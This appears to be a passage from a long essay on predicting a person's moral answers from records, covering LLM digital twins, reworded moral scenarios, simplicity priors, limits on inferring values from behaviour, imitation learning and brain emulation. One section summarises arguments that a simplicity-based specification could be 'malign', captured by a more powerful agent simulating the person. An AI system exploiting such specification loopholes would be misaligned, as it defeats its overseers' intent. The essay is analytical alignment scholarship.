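Park and colleagues' results are more favourable. They compared how often a simulation agreed with the person it represented and with a generic simulation given no personal information. Simulations given only demographic details matched the generic simulation 75% of the time and the person 61%, the same kind of failure that Peng and colleagues had found. Simulations given interviews and survey answers matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the person 73%. The two studies used different models, questions and information about each person, so it is hard to say which of these explains the difference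 in results. The questions probably explain some of it, since the General Social Survey asks about standard subjects on which people's attitudes tend to go together, while many of Peng and colleagues' studies used material nobody had seen before.

Both teams found that simulated people resemble one another too much. The twins' answers varied less than the real participants' on 154 of Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes. In Park and colleagues' study, the simulated answers had 70% of the real participants' spread when the models were given demographic details, and 87% when they were given interviews and survey answers. A twin of Ana would therefore tend to lose her most unusual opinions, which her family would also be least able to guess. Newer models don't always do better. Park and colleagues note that GPT-4o, an older model, showed little of this narrowing when it had only demographic details.

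In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested twins built on other models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B. They also found that the twins reproduced the general pattern of a person's answers fairly well but were much weaker on single questions, where their correlations with people were mostly below 0.30. On about half the tasks, the twins did no better than chance. Their answers were also more sensible than people's. In one scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine because they would rather allow a harm than cause one. Twins built on DeepSeek V3.1 refused it 9.4% of the time. The rates were lower still for the four other models whose rates Zhang and Ma describe, with the lowest at 0.2%.

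Zhang and Ma also tested whether twins can follow people through time, using repeated surveys of the same people during the COVID-19 pandemic. They told the models the right date or an earlier one, and described either real recent events or invented ones. Accuracy barely changed, although the models usually recognised the dates and events in the prompt. DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy stayed between 76.5% and 77.0% whatever the researchers told it about the date. Perhaps people's answers changed too little for the date to matter much. But Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, cite a benchmark in which 15 language models, tested on seven large social surveys, were also poor at reproducing change over time. A record made from Ana's answers in one year would be a weak guide to what she would have thought twenty years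 later.

### When a few words change the meaning

A slight change to a familiar moral question can make it unfamiliar. Dillion and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues suspected that the scenarios were too close to the model's training text. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), they changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in each of 30 scenarios from that study, so that the sentence looked much the same but meant something else.

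They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur the same instructions and some example ratings, and asked each model ten times. These are the average ratings for four of the pairs.

| Original act | Reworded act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
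| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | Cutting it off to shave him | −2.94 to +0.48 | −3.90 to −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Campaigning to free rightfully convicted ones | +2.60 to −1.35 | +3.86 to +3.81 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour | Closing it on an elderly mosquito | −2.36 to +1.22 | −3.47 to −3.28 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | Setting traps to kill rats | −2.78 to +1.24 | −3.96 to −1.59 |

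Across all 30 pairs, rewording the acts changed people's average ratings by 2.20 points. It changed GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75, Llama's by 1.18 and Centaur's by 1.25. Centaur's ratings correlated with people's at 0.99 on the original acts and 0.61 on the reworded ones. Llama's correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.64, so Centaur's extra training on millions of human choices did not help here.

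The experiment has several weaknesses. Some of the reworded acts are absurd, such as rescuing a tree from an injured kitten or offering to help a neighbour paint his dog. The instructions said that such wording was not a mistake, but it is unclear what a rating of these acts means. The models were also old by late 2026. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and GPT-3.5 is older.

One statistical comparison gave a weaker result than the rest. Schröder and colleagues checked how closely ratings of the reworded acts followed ratings of the originals, reasoning that a judge who misses the change will rate both alike. The correlation was 0.54 for people and 0.83 for Centaur, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. In a second test, separate lines for people and Centaur fit the ratings significantly better than a single line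 for both.

The choice of acts also explains part of the drop from 0.99 to 0.61. People's average rating of every original act was nearly two points or more from neutral, so a model could score very highly just by sorting good acts from bad. After rewording, 28 of the 30 averages were closer to neutral than that, so a model also had to predict how good or bad people found each act. The 0.99 was therefore weaker evidence of human-like judgment than it appeared. On a harder set of acts, even the original models might have scored well below it without rewording.

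Schröder and colleagues argue that language models generalise to text that looks similar rather than text that means something similar. Delphi's results suggest that this is not always true. The system, built on a 2019 model and trained on moral verdicts, could distinguish killing a bear to save a child from killing one to please a child. But these were everyday situations like those it had learned from, and its answers to stranger questions were much less dependable. Prompts may matter as well. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) discusses the rewording experiment alongside work by Lutz and colleagues, who used careful prompts to get some models to approximate the range of people's answers, but found that small changes in formatting could alter the results dramatically.

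No one seems to have directly repeated the experiment on 2026 models. The closest work, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), measures how much 22 models change their moral choices when the surrounding details change, and compares them with people in a survey. The models range from 4 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. Letting the newer models reason at length before answering changed the results only marginally.

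Current models would probably do much better on Schröder and colleagues' items. A model that rates a shave as if it were a humiliation has misread the item, and Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that related mistakes, with negations and opposites, have become rarer as models have grown. But better reading may not be enough to match people. A model that understands that the lift door closed on a mosquito must still predict that people will rate this +1.22, when zero would seem just as reasonable. Claude Opus 5.5, far stronger than any model in the rewording experiment, still played Park and colleagues' economic games more selfishly than the people it was imitating.

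### The same verdict with different motives

A predictor can also get the verdict right while missing something that contributes to it. Wu and Dreher compared five models with two groups, of 125 and 742 people, who had read about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing. The physician either keeps quiet, reports it within the hospital, reports it to a regulator, or tells a newspaper. Everyone rated the physician's moral character and possible motives on six-point scales. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b from 2025. Each model answered as people whose demographic details matched the participants'.

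The models' average character ratings followed a similar pattern to people's, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.95 for the smaller group. But the comparison covered only four situations, so a high correlation was easy to get, and Llama rated going to the newspaper no better than silence. Like people, all five models rated a physician who speaks up as having a better character than one who doesn't.

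The models and people disagreed about why the physician spoke up. People rated the physician's wish to help others about the same whether the physician spoke up or kept quiet, but every model rated it higher when the physician spoke up, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also rated the physician's hostility towards colleagues 0.66 points higher when the physician spoke up, while the models' ratings showed small or inconsistent changes.

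Wu and Dreher also found that people who thought the physician meant to harm a colleague tended to rate the physician's character lower. This link was significantly weaker in four of the five models, and in the fifth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference narrowly missed significance. The analysis can't show that suspicion caused the lower ratings, because everyone gave both ratings together. Many of the models' ratings were also bunched at the top of the scale, which can distort such comparisons.

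If the link is real, it should produce different verdicts in new cases. In the story, nobody states the physician's motive, and speaking up is right on almost any view, so people will approve whether they care a good deal about motives or hardly at all. Suppose instead that the physician reports genuine fraud only to ruin a rival. The act is the same and its results are just as good, but the motive is now plainly bad. Someone who cares about motives will think much less of the physician, while a model that gives hostility little weight will still give a favorable verdict. Wu and Dreher didn't test such a case, so this is a prediction from their results.

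Ana's question about votes can separate motive from act in the same way. One person might make forty copies of herself to get more work done, and another might make forty to outvote her neighbours, with the same rule for counting the copies' votes in both cases. If Ana's opinion depends on why the copies exist, a predictor could miss this even after matching her on thousands of ordinary questions, because in those questions good acts mostly come with good motives.

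### Judging people by more than one act

New moral questions often combine familiar parts. If a model's judgment of a combination followed from its judgments of the parts, researchers could be more confident in its judgments of untested combinations. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was true of ten models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They didn't ask the models to imitate anyone, so the results concern the models' own judgments.

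The researchers first described pairs of people by one act each and asked the models which person was morally better. They used the choices to give each of 229 acts an Elo rating, as in chess, where a win earns more points against a higher-rated opponent. They then described each person by two acts and rated 160 such combinations in the same way. The sum of the two acts' ratings explained 73% of the variation in the combined ratings, so the models' judgment of two acts together mostly followed from their judgments of each act.

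The consistent exception came when Zhang and colleagues compared people who had done something extremely virtuous and something slightly wrong with people who had done two slightly virtuous things. The scores for the separate acts added up to nearly the same total in both groups, but all ten models rated the first group higher, by 35 points on average. Under the usual Elo formula, that means winning about 55% of direct comparisons. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research on people in which the worst deed dominated the overall judgment when someone had done both good and bad things, and good deeds only partly made up for it.

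Zhang and colleagues put five such comparisons to 25 people, who were divided. Going by their average ratings, ten models from nine companies all favoured the person with the extreme virtue in every comparison. The human sample is small, but the contrast fits the loss of variety found in the twin studies.

Suppose Ana would also choose the person with two small kindnesses, because she thought that a hero who cheats is still a cheat. A predictor that fell back on its underlying model would mispredict her answers to this kind of case every time, and always in the same direction. Her 10,000 answers could correct it if enough of them were about people who had done both good and bad things.

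## Can a person's recorded answers settle what they would say to a new question?

Suppose Ana judges people by what they meant to do. She thinks a would-be poisoner who mixes up the bottles and hurts nobody has done something terrible, and a careful driver who hits a child running into the road has done nothing wrong. Suppose also that a predictor trained on her answers has learned to judge by outcome instead. Intentions and outcomes mostly match, so the two rules usually agree. If they agree in 9,980 of Ana's 10,000 recorded cases, the predictor matches her on those, misses the other 20, and scores 99.8%.

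Her family then asks the predictor about new cases, and in half of them the two rules give opposite verdicts. The predictor is right only where the rules agree, so its accuracy falls to 50%, no better than chance. Her family could not have predicted this from its earlier score of 99.8%, because people change some of their answers when asked again, and 20 misses in 10,000 would look like ordinary inconsistency.

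Those 20 cases hold enough information to choose between the two rules. If Ana follows her own rule 95% of the time and sided with intention in 19 of the 20, her answers are about 10²³ times as likely under the intention rule as under the outcome rule. An analyst who thought to compare the two could easily tell which fits better. But the record can't separate the intention rule from "Judge by intention, unless the case involves copies of a person, and then judge by outcome." None of the 10,000 cases involves copies, so these two rules give the same verdict on all of them.

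This problem is called underdetermination, which means that several models fit all the data but disagree about new cases. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) points out that the problem is general, since any finite set of observations is consistent with infinitely many functions. Most people would dismiss the rule about copies as contrived, and they would probably be right, but they would be relying on a preference they already had rather than on Ana's answers.

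Every learning method has such a preference, which researchers call its inductive bias, and it determines the answers to questions the data don't settle. In a predictor built on a language model, the bias comes partly from other people's writing and partly from the way the model is built and trained, and nobody chose it to suit Ana. A bias towards similar wording may explain the models' failures in Schröder and colleagues' rewording experiment.

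### Preferring the simplest explanation

Simplicity is the most popular candidate for a good bias. Kolmogorov complexity formalises the idea by measuring an object's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A learner that favours simplicity might give each model a starting weight of 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in its shortest program, so each extra bit halves the weight.

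The outcome rule can be patched with a list of the 20 cases where Ana departs from it. Picking out 20 cases from 10,000 takes about 205 bits, roughly the information in 26 characters of text. If Ana is perfectly consistent, the patched rule and the intention rule both fit her answers exactly, and the simpler one is whichever has the shorter program. That is the intention rule if it is less than 205 bits longer than the plain outcome rule. It may not be, because a description of a case usually states the outcome, whereas the intention often has to be worked out, and a program that does this could be long.

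The comparison also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes all lengths by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages. A language in which intentions take an extra 300 bits to describe could reverse the result.

In 2012 Christiano proposed defining a person as the simplest model consistent with all of their recorded inputs and outputs. For Ana's 10,000 questions qᵢ and answers aᵢ, that model is the shortest program M such that M(qᵢ) = aᵢ for every i, and her answer to a new question q is defined as M(q). The definition is attractive because nobody needs a theory of Ana to write it down. Christiano only wanted a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without caveats.

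A few months earlier, however, *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) gave reasons why definitions of this kind might pick out the wrong thing. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour may consist essentially of that description. It would then model the whole universe without isolating anything about the person.

The Solomonoff prior weights each program by 2^(−length). According to the online essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the shortest program that predicts a person's typing might simulate the entire universe, even though locating the typing within that simulation is likely to be very complicated. The essay suggests that simulating the universe is probably simpler than simulating the Earth, because the universe had simpler initial conditions.

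Such a program would be useless for Ana's question about votes. It matches her record by replaying history, including the times people asked her questions. Nobody in that history asked her about copies, and the program has no obvious place to insert the new question.

Christiano's other main hazard is that someone else might be simulating the person. An agent with far greater resources could simulate the experiment to predict the person's answers, and if it could also alter the person's surroundings, it could control the results without the person noticing. The shortest description that produces Ana's 10,000 answers might take them from that agent's simulation, and the agent could then give any answer at all to the next question. Christiano thought that changes to the measure of complexity might deal with individual hazards, but saw no ready solution to all of them.

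These hazards apply to the definition and to a system powerful enough to act on it. Nobody can compute the shortest program in general, and training present-day predictors doesn't involve searching through universes. A smaller lesson still applies to ordinary predictors, which is that a short explanation of Ana's answers may not describe Ana herself.

### Values and mistakes

Some people who consult a record want to separate the person's values from the person's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this cannot be done from behaviour alone, even with a preference for simpler explanations.

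They describe a person with two components. The reward function R scores every action in every situation and represents what the person values. The planner p turns those values into behaviour, and it contains all the person's good sense, biases and blunders. Applying p to R produces the policy π, which is what the person does in each situation, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to infer p and R from it.

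Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's policy π perfectly. Even then, for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π, namely the planner that ignores R and always outputs π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no values. Whatever an agent does to serve the person's values, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes its shortfall at least half the largest possible.

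One might expect simplicity to dispose of a planner that ignores values. It doesn't, because that explanation is among the simplest available. Any pair (p, R) yields π when one applies p to R, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. Three absurd pairs are hardly more complex than π:

- The person values nothing, and the planner outputs π regardless.
- The person is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what they do.
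- The person values the opposite of what they do, and always picks the worst option by their own lights.

Preferring simpler accounts of a person also doesn't separate a sensible account from its mirror image. Suppose Ana cares about animals and mostly acts accordingly, with some lapses. If we reverse the sign of both her values and her way of pursuing them, we get an account in which she hates animals but pursues her aims so badly that she treats them kindly, with the same lapses. The two accounts predict identical behaviour and are about equally long. These results hold for any programming language that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or choosing the highest-scoring action.

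Armstrong and Mindermann go on to conjecture that a reasonable account of a person is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account would have to include such details and the judgment that they were errors.

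None of this limits how well an observer can predict Ana's answers. The theorem assumes an observer who can already predict everything she would do, and all the rival accounts of her values give the same predictions. In practice an observer knows only part of π. An account of Ana's values can help them guess the rest, but it is then only a tool for prediction.

The result does limit attempts to improve on Ana's answers. If she favours one vote per copy after hearing a slick argument, her questioners might say that she was misled or that she learned something. They can't tell which from her behaviour, because it doesn't determine what belongs to R and what belongs to p. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as rational, since they often agree about one another's mistakes.

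Such assumptions could draw on more than behaviour. The online essay *normative assumptions need not be complex* considers one based on searching an agent's code for a component that scores histories and another that uses those scores to choose actions. An emulation of Ana would contain her own mechanism to search, although her brain may not have such distinct parts. A predictor's code could also be searched, but a component found there might have nothing to do with how Ana thought.

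### Bounds on choices in new environments

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how well AI agents can be predicted, and they make strong assumptions about the agents. They assume that an agent acts on an internal model of cause and effect (other theorems suggest that agents able to cope with many environments must learn one) and always chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume that, in the environment where observers watch the agent, its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct and the observers can see how well each action turned out.

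In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Blood pressure affects the disease, and 40% of patients have blood pressure at a particular level, z. In the environment where the AI learned, A succeeds for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI prefers B. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at z. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models, either of which the AI could have learned. Both reproduce the original data exactly, including how often each blood pressure level coincides with success.

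| | Success of A | Success of B | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

An observer with unlimited data on the original patients could not say which treatment the AI will choose for the new ones.

The data still narrow the possibilities. Let P_d(z) be the share of original patients on treatment d who had blood pressure z, and P_d(z, success) the share who had it and also did well. The data show what happens to these patients at z. For everyone else, anything might happen at z. So the AI's expected success rate for treatment d, with blood pressure fixed at z, lies between

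P_d(z, success) and P_d(z, success) + 1 − P_d(z).

The range is 20% to 80% for A and 40% to 100% for B. Observers can rule out a treatment if and only if the top of its range lies below the bottom of another's. Here the ranges overlap, so either choice remains possible. Cleverer analysis of the same data can't help, because whenever the ranges overlap, there are two internal models that both fit everything observed but lead to different choices. A more general formula covers agents that see further information about each case.

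Watching the agent in several environments narrows the ranges. But if the agent learns only that the environment has changed, and not how, its past behaviour rules out nothing.

Ana doesn't satisfy these assumptions. Her choices depend on wording and question order, so she isn't a consistent maximiser of anything, and nobody recorded how much utility each of her answers brought her. But relaxing the assumptions makes prediction harder, because more models then fit the data. In the medical example, the AI might rate B as much as 40 percentage points worse than A. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the AI's beliefs to be slightly wrong, that maximum rose to 55.

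The theorem therefore bears on predicting answers, at least by analogy. The width of each range is 1 − P_d(z), the share of past cases in which the new condition did not hold. If Ana often judged cases of a certain kind, her record limits what she would say about that kind. As the share of cases in which the condition held falls towards zero, the range widens towards 0 to 100%. Ana's record has no cases involving copies, so the range for those is the full 0 to 100%.

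A predictor can give a confident answer about copies only by adding an assumption, such as that Ana resembles living people who shared her other views. This assumption could well be good, but researchers can test it only on living people, not on Ana.

By one definition, a decision is fair if the person affected would have done equally well had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues also prove that any behaviour by an agent is compatible with it believing its decisions are fair in this sense, and with it believing they are far from fair. This limits what an observer can infer about the agent's beliefs, but not about what it will do next.

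### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

van Rooij and colleagues offer a more sweeping argument. They claim to prove that nobody can make a system behave like a human by training it on examples of human behaviour, because the computation would take too long. If they are right, a good predictor of Ana is out of reach however many questions she answered.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and may use any learning method, present or future. The engineer can draw as many pairs (s, b) as desired from a distribution D, where s is a situation and b is something a human might do in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of human-like ones in situation s. The task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

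Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here n measures the complexity of the situations, and |B_s| / |B| is the chance that a random guess would be human-like. The margin ε(n) may be tiny, provided it doesn't shrink too fast as n grows, and the engineer doesn't need to succeed every time. The theorem is that no method can do this in a time that grows only polynomially with n.

The proof reduces a known hard problem to this one. In the hard problem, someone receives samples of strings x, each with a label y that is 0 or 1, and is promised that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that deciding which is true is intractable. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could run it on the samples, test the resulting program on fresh ones, and answer "predictable"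 if it beat chance. That would solve the hard problem quickly, so no such learning method can exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that van Rooij and colleagues introduce the distribution D as a description of human behaviour, but their proof lets D be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. So the theorem shows that no fast method learns every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew in outline. It leaves open whether human behaviour is one of the distributions that are hard to learn.

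Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would work with image labels in place of human behaviour. It would then show that computers can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones, or to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, which they learned to do over a decade ago. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, so a learner can rule out most distributions from the start. A learner whose inductive bias suits that structure might succeed where a general method would fail. Guerzhoy claims only that the proof leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable.

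*Computational Brain & Behavior*, which carried the original paper, published this reply in 2026. In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) notes that the result also depends on standard but unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP, roughly the claim that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve.

Guerzhoy's objection seems to defeat the theorem as a statement about people. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that today's systems can't meet even the theorem's low standard, but Park and colleagues' simulations matched people's survey answers about twice as often as random guessing would. This result is consistent with the theorem, which concerns what happens as situations grow more complex, but it shows that the theorem is a poor guide to how well a predictor of one person will do on questions of ordinary length.

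The proof does not work for human behaviour, so it sets no limit on predicting a person's answers or values. If it had worked, it would have severely limited how well their answers could be predicted.

### Asking where the models disagree

While the person is alive, we can ask them more questions, but the choice of questions matters. Only one in 500 of Ana's recorded cases separates intention from outcome, so 100 more of the same kind would probably include none. We would learn much more from five cases written to separate the two rules. If Ana follows her own rule 90% of the time and sides with intention in all five, the odds in favour of the intention rule rise by a factor of 9⁵, about 59,000.

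Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm with guarantees. Their imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the person, with weights that add up to 1. When the person acts, the imitator multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to the action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. It then ranks the candidates by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the candidates ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more candidates.

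The imitator takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any serious candidate assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person instead.

Suppose three equally weighted candidate models of Ana give probabilities of 70%, 60% and 20% that she would favour one vote per copy. The imitator answers yes with probability 20% and no with probability 30%, the lowest probability any candidate gives each answer. The other 50% of the time, it asks Ana. If she says yes, the weights become 47%, 40% and 13%. With α set at 0.2, the third candidate drops out. The next time the question comes up, the imitator answers yes with probability 60% and no with probability 30%, and asks Ana only 10% of the time.

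If every candidate had given "yes" a 70% probability, the imitator would have answered yes 70% of the time without asking Ana. It asks her when the candidates disagree about how likely she is to say yes, not when they agree that she is torn. A scheme that asked about every close call would waste her time on questions she could answer either way.

Cohen and colleagues assume that the true model of the person is on the list and starts with weight w. They prove that the probability of the imitator ever dropping the true model from consideration is at most α/w. In the example, this bound is 0.2 ÷ ⅓, or 60%, so α should be much smaller. An α of 0.001 would lower the bound to 0.3%. They also prove that the imitator's behaviour converges on the person's as long as the true model remains under consideration.

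The number of questions also has a limit of sorts. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t, and there are |A| possible actions, then

the expected sum of θ_t³ over all steps ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

Since the sum is finite, the probability of asking must fall toward zero. But the bound is very large, about 170 billion with two possible answers, w = ⅓ and α = 0.001.

The algorithm asked far fewer questions in a small test. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients by making four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the place should have a Michelin star. The algorithm had about half a million candidate models of the agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, roughly 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it asked the agent about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit.

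The paper's last theorem shows that a harmful event that would be very unlikely with the person in charge throughout remains unlikely with the imitator in charge, provided that the true model remains among those the imitator considers and the world responds the same way whoever chose the action. The guarantee is weak because, as the event's probability with the person in charge falls, the upper bound on its probability with the imitator in charge falls much more slowly.

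All this depends on the true model being on the list. Cohen and colleagues suggest including every program that computes a policy and giving shorter programs more weight, so the initial preference is again for simplicity. They concede that in many practical settings the true model will not be on the list. If all the candidates came from the same language model, they could agree on a wrong answer, and the imitator would then never ask the person. All ten language models favoured flawed heroes where people were divided, which suggests that shared mistakes of this kind are common.

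Asking the person also stops working once they can no longer answer. Cohen and colleagues designed the imitator so that training never ends. Its questions become rarer, but no theorem establishes a date after which it no longer needs the person. Candidates that have given the same answers for years are likely to give different ones on a new subject, as the intention rule and the rule with an exception for copies do.

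After Ana's death, the imitator in the example still has a 50% chance of needing to ask her. Her family could accept silence in those cases, which would at least show them where her recorded answers are not enough. If they wanted an answer every time, they could scale up the remaining probabilities, which turns 20% yes and 30% no into 40% and 60%. Or they could average the three candidates, which gives 50% yes. Ana's answers don't determine which of these methods to use, so her family would have to choose.

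If Ana's brain had been preserved, an emulation of it could answer new questions for her. Its answers could replace hers only if it modelled her accurately. If it had free parameters, which modellers fit because nobody has measured them, different versions of Ana could still be consistent with the data, as they can be with her recorded answers.

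## Does copying the brain's mechanism guarantee the right answers?

A program that emulates the Commodore 64, a home computer from the 1980s, can run games its programmer never tried. The program reproduces the original machine's instruction set and timing. Every game for that machine consists of those instructions, so an untested game should run as it did on the original. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, an article from the Carboncopies Foundation, which works on brain emulation, uses this example to explain the term "emulation".

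The argument for emulating Ana has the same form. Her answer to any question results from the parts of her brain acting on one another by local rules. If an emulation has the same parts, starting in the same state and following the same rules, then the same question in the same circumstances should lead it to an answer she could have given. It should also give each answer about as often as she would.

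Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, use weather forecasting as an analogy. One forecast extrapolates from the temperature and rainfall of previous days, and another simulates the currents of the atmosphere. The two might do equally well in an ordinary week, but Linssen and Koene expect the simulation to cope better with weather unlike the data used to build it.

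Copying the mechanism is a good response to the problem of new questions, which defeats a learned predictor. The question about votes for copies is new to Ana, but while she thinks about it, each of her synapses receives the same sort of signals as when she thinks about a broken promise. So a modeller of her brain needs rules that are accurate for ordinary signals, which laboratory measurements can cover. A model trained on her answers has to extrapolate to a kind of question that its data doesn't cover.

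But this depends on copying enough of the mechanism. Engineers designed the Commodore 64 and documented what each instruction does, so someone writing an emulator can mostly ignore the silicon. Even so, some programmers exploited undocumented quirks of the graphics chip, and an emulator written from the manuals could run ordinary games perfectly but fail on theirs. Nobody has a manual for the brain, and neuroscientists don't yet know which details they can safely ignore. Zanichelli and colleagues list electrical connections between neurons, particular proteins, signalling chemicals and non-neuronal cells among the details that might matter. They also treat accuracy as separate from whether a model counts as an emulation, so an emulation can be inaccurate.

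### From a scan to a running brain

Researchers measure a brain's wiring better than its other features, but they still miss some of it. Linssen and Koene point out that if connections between neurons store memories, missing some could erase or distort a person's memories, as amnesia does. The fly connectomes also lack electrical synapses, through which current passes directly from one neuron to another. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, Eve Marder, a neuroscientist who studies small circuits, warns that models built without these synapses will miss many parallel pathways.

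Modellers also need to know whether each neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours, which depends largely on the signalling chemical it releases. Electron microscope images show little of this, so researchers train software to infer the chemical from the appearance of the synapse. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, change how neurons respond in general; serotonin and dopamine are examples. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More*, cites evidence that neuromodulators act on every neuron and synapse in the worm *C. elegans*, and that they can switch a whole circuit on or off. A connectome leaves out neuromodulators, as well as hormones such as testosterone.

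Each neuron then needs an equation. The usual simple one is the leaky integrate-and-fire model:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I

Here V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting voltage, I is the combined effect of its inputs, and τ is a time constant. With no input, V leaks back toward V₀, and the gap between them shrinks to about 37% of its size in each interval of length τ. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. More detailed models split a neuron into many compartments, each with its own ion channels, the pores through which charged particles flow.

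Modellers take some of the time constants, thresholds and connection strengths from laboratory measurements, often on other animals, and treat the rest as free parameters. A modeller can give each of a fly's 50 million synapses its own strength, which leaves 50 million numbers to fit, or assume that all synapses are equally strong, which leaves one number but is certainly false.

A connectome also captures a single moment, whereas a living brain's connections change with experience. Adriane Otopalik of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that it seemed odd to design a model that ignores this. Without rules for learning, an emulation of Ana might still give a first reaction. But it would probably retain little from a month of reading and argument, so it couldn't give the answer she would have reached on reflection.

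The last requirement is a real or simulated body whose senses and muscles connect to the right neurons. The table, based mainly on Zanichelli and colleagues' 2025 survey, shows how far researchers have got with each requirement.

| | Worm (about 300 neurons) | Fly (about 140,000 in the brain) | Mouse (about 70 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Measured in about ten animals | Measured for the whole adult brain | Measured in one cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with corrections unfinished |
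| Electrical behaviour of neurons | Measured in a few, inferred for the others | Measurements scarce; models often use one simple equation for all | Fairly well measured in the cortex |
| Connection strengths | Mostly fitted | Estimated from synapse counts, then scaled or fitted | Estimated from samples, then fitted |
| Neuromodulators and learning | Largely missing from models | Largely missing from models | Largely missing from models |
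| Body | Simulated, with muscles | Simulated, often with trained controllers | Absent from the main cortex models |

### Worms, flies and mice

Researchers published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, but nobody has yet reproduced the worm's full behaviour. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. Its builders checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings and set the values for the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms. The simulated worm moves towards a chemical in the zigzag path that real worms take.

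Zanichelli and colleagues describe two findings that help explain the slow progress. Randi and colleagues activated worm neurons with light and recorded how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Other researchers found that 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. So a model assembled from several worms isn't a copy of any one of them, and people presumably differ far more than worms do.

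In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (The Transmitter, 2026), researchers propose to map the worm's molecules as well as its neurons and wiring, and to build a model from the bottom up. They describe this as the first real attempt, forty years after the wiring diagram was published.

Emulation of the fly brain has advanced furthest relative to the brain's size. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu and colleagues modelled the whole adult brain, with more than 127,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Every neuron follows the simple equation above. One neuron's effect on another is the number of synapses between them, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition, multiplied by a scale factor that is the same throughout the brain. This factor is the only free parameter, and Shiu and colleagues set it so that stimulating the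 sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second drove a motor neuron for the fly's mouthpart to about 80% of its maximum rate.

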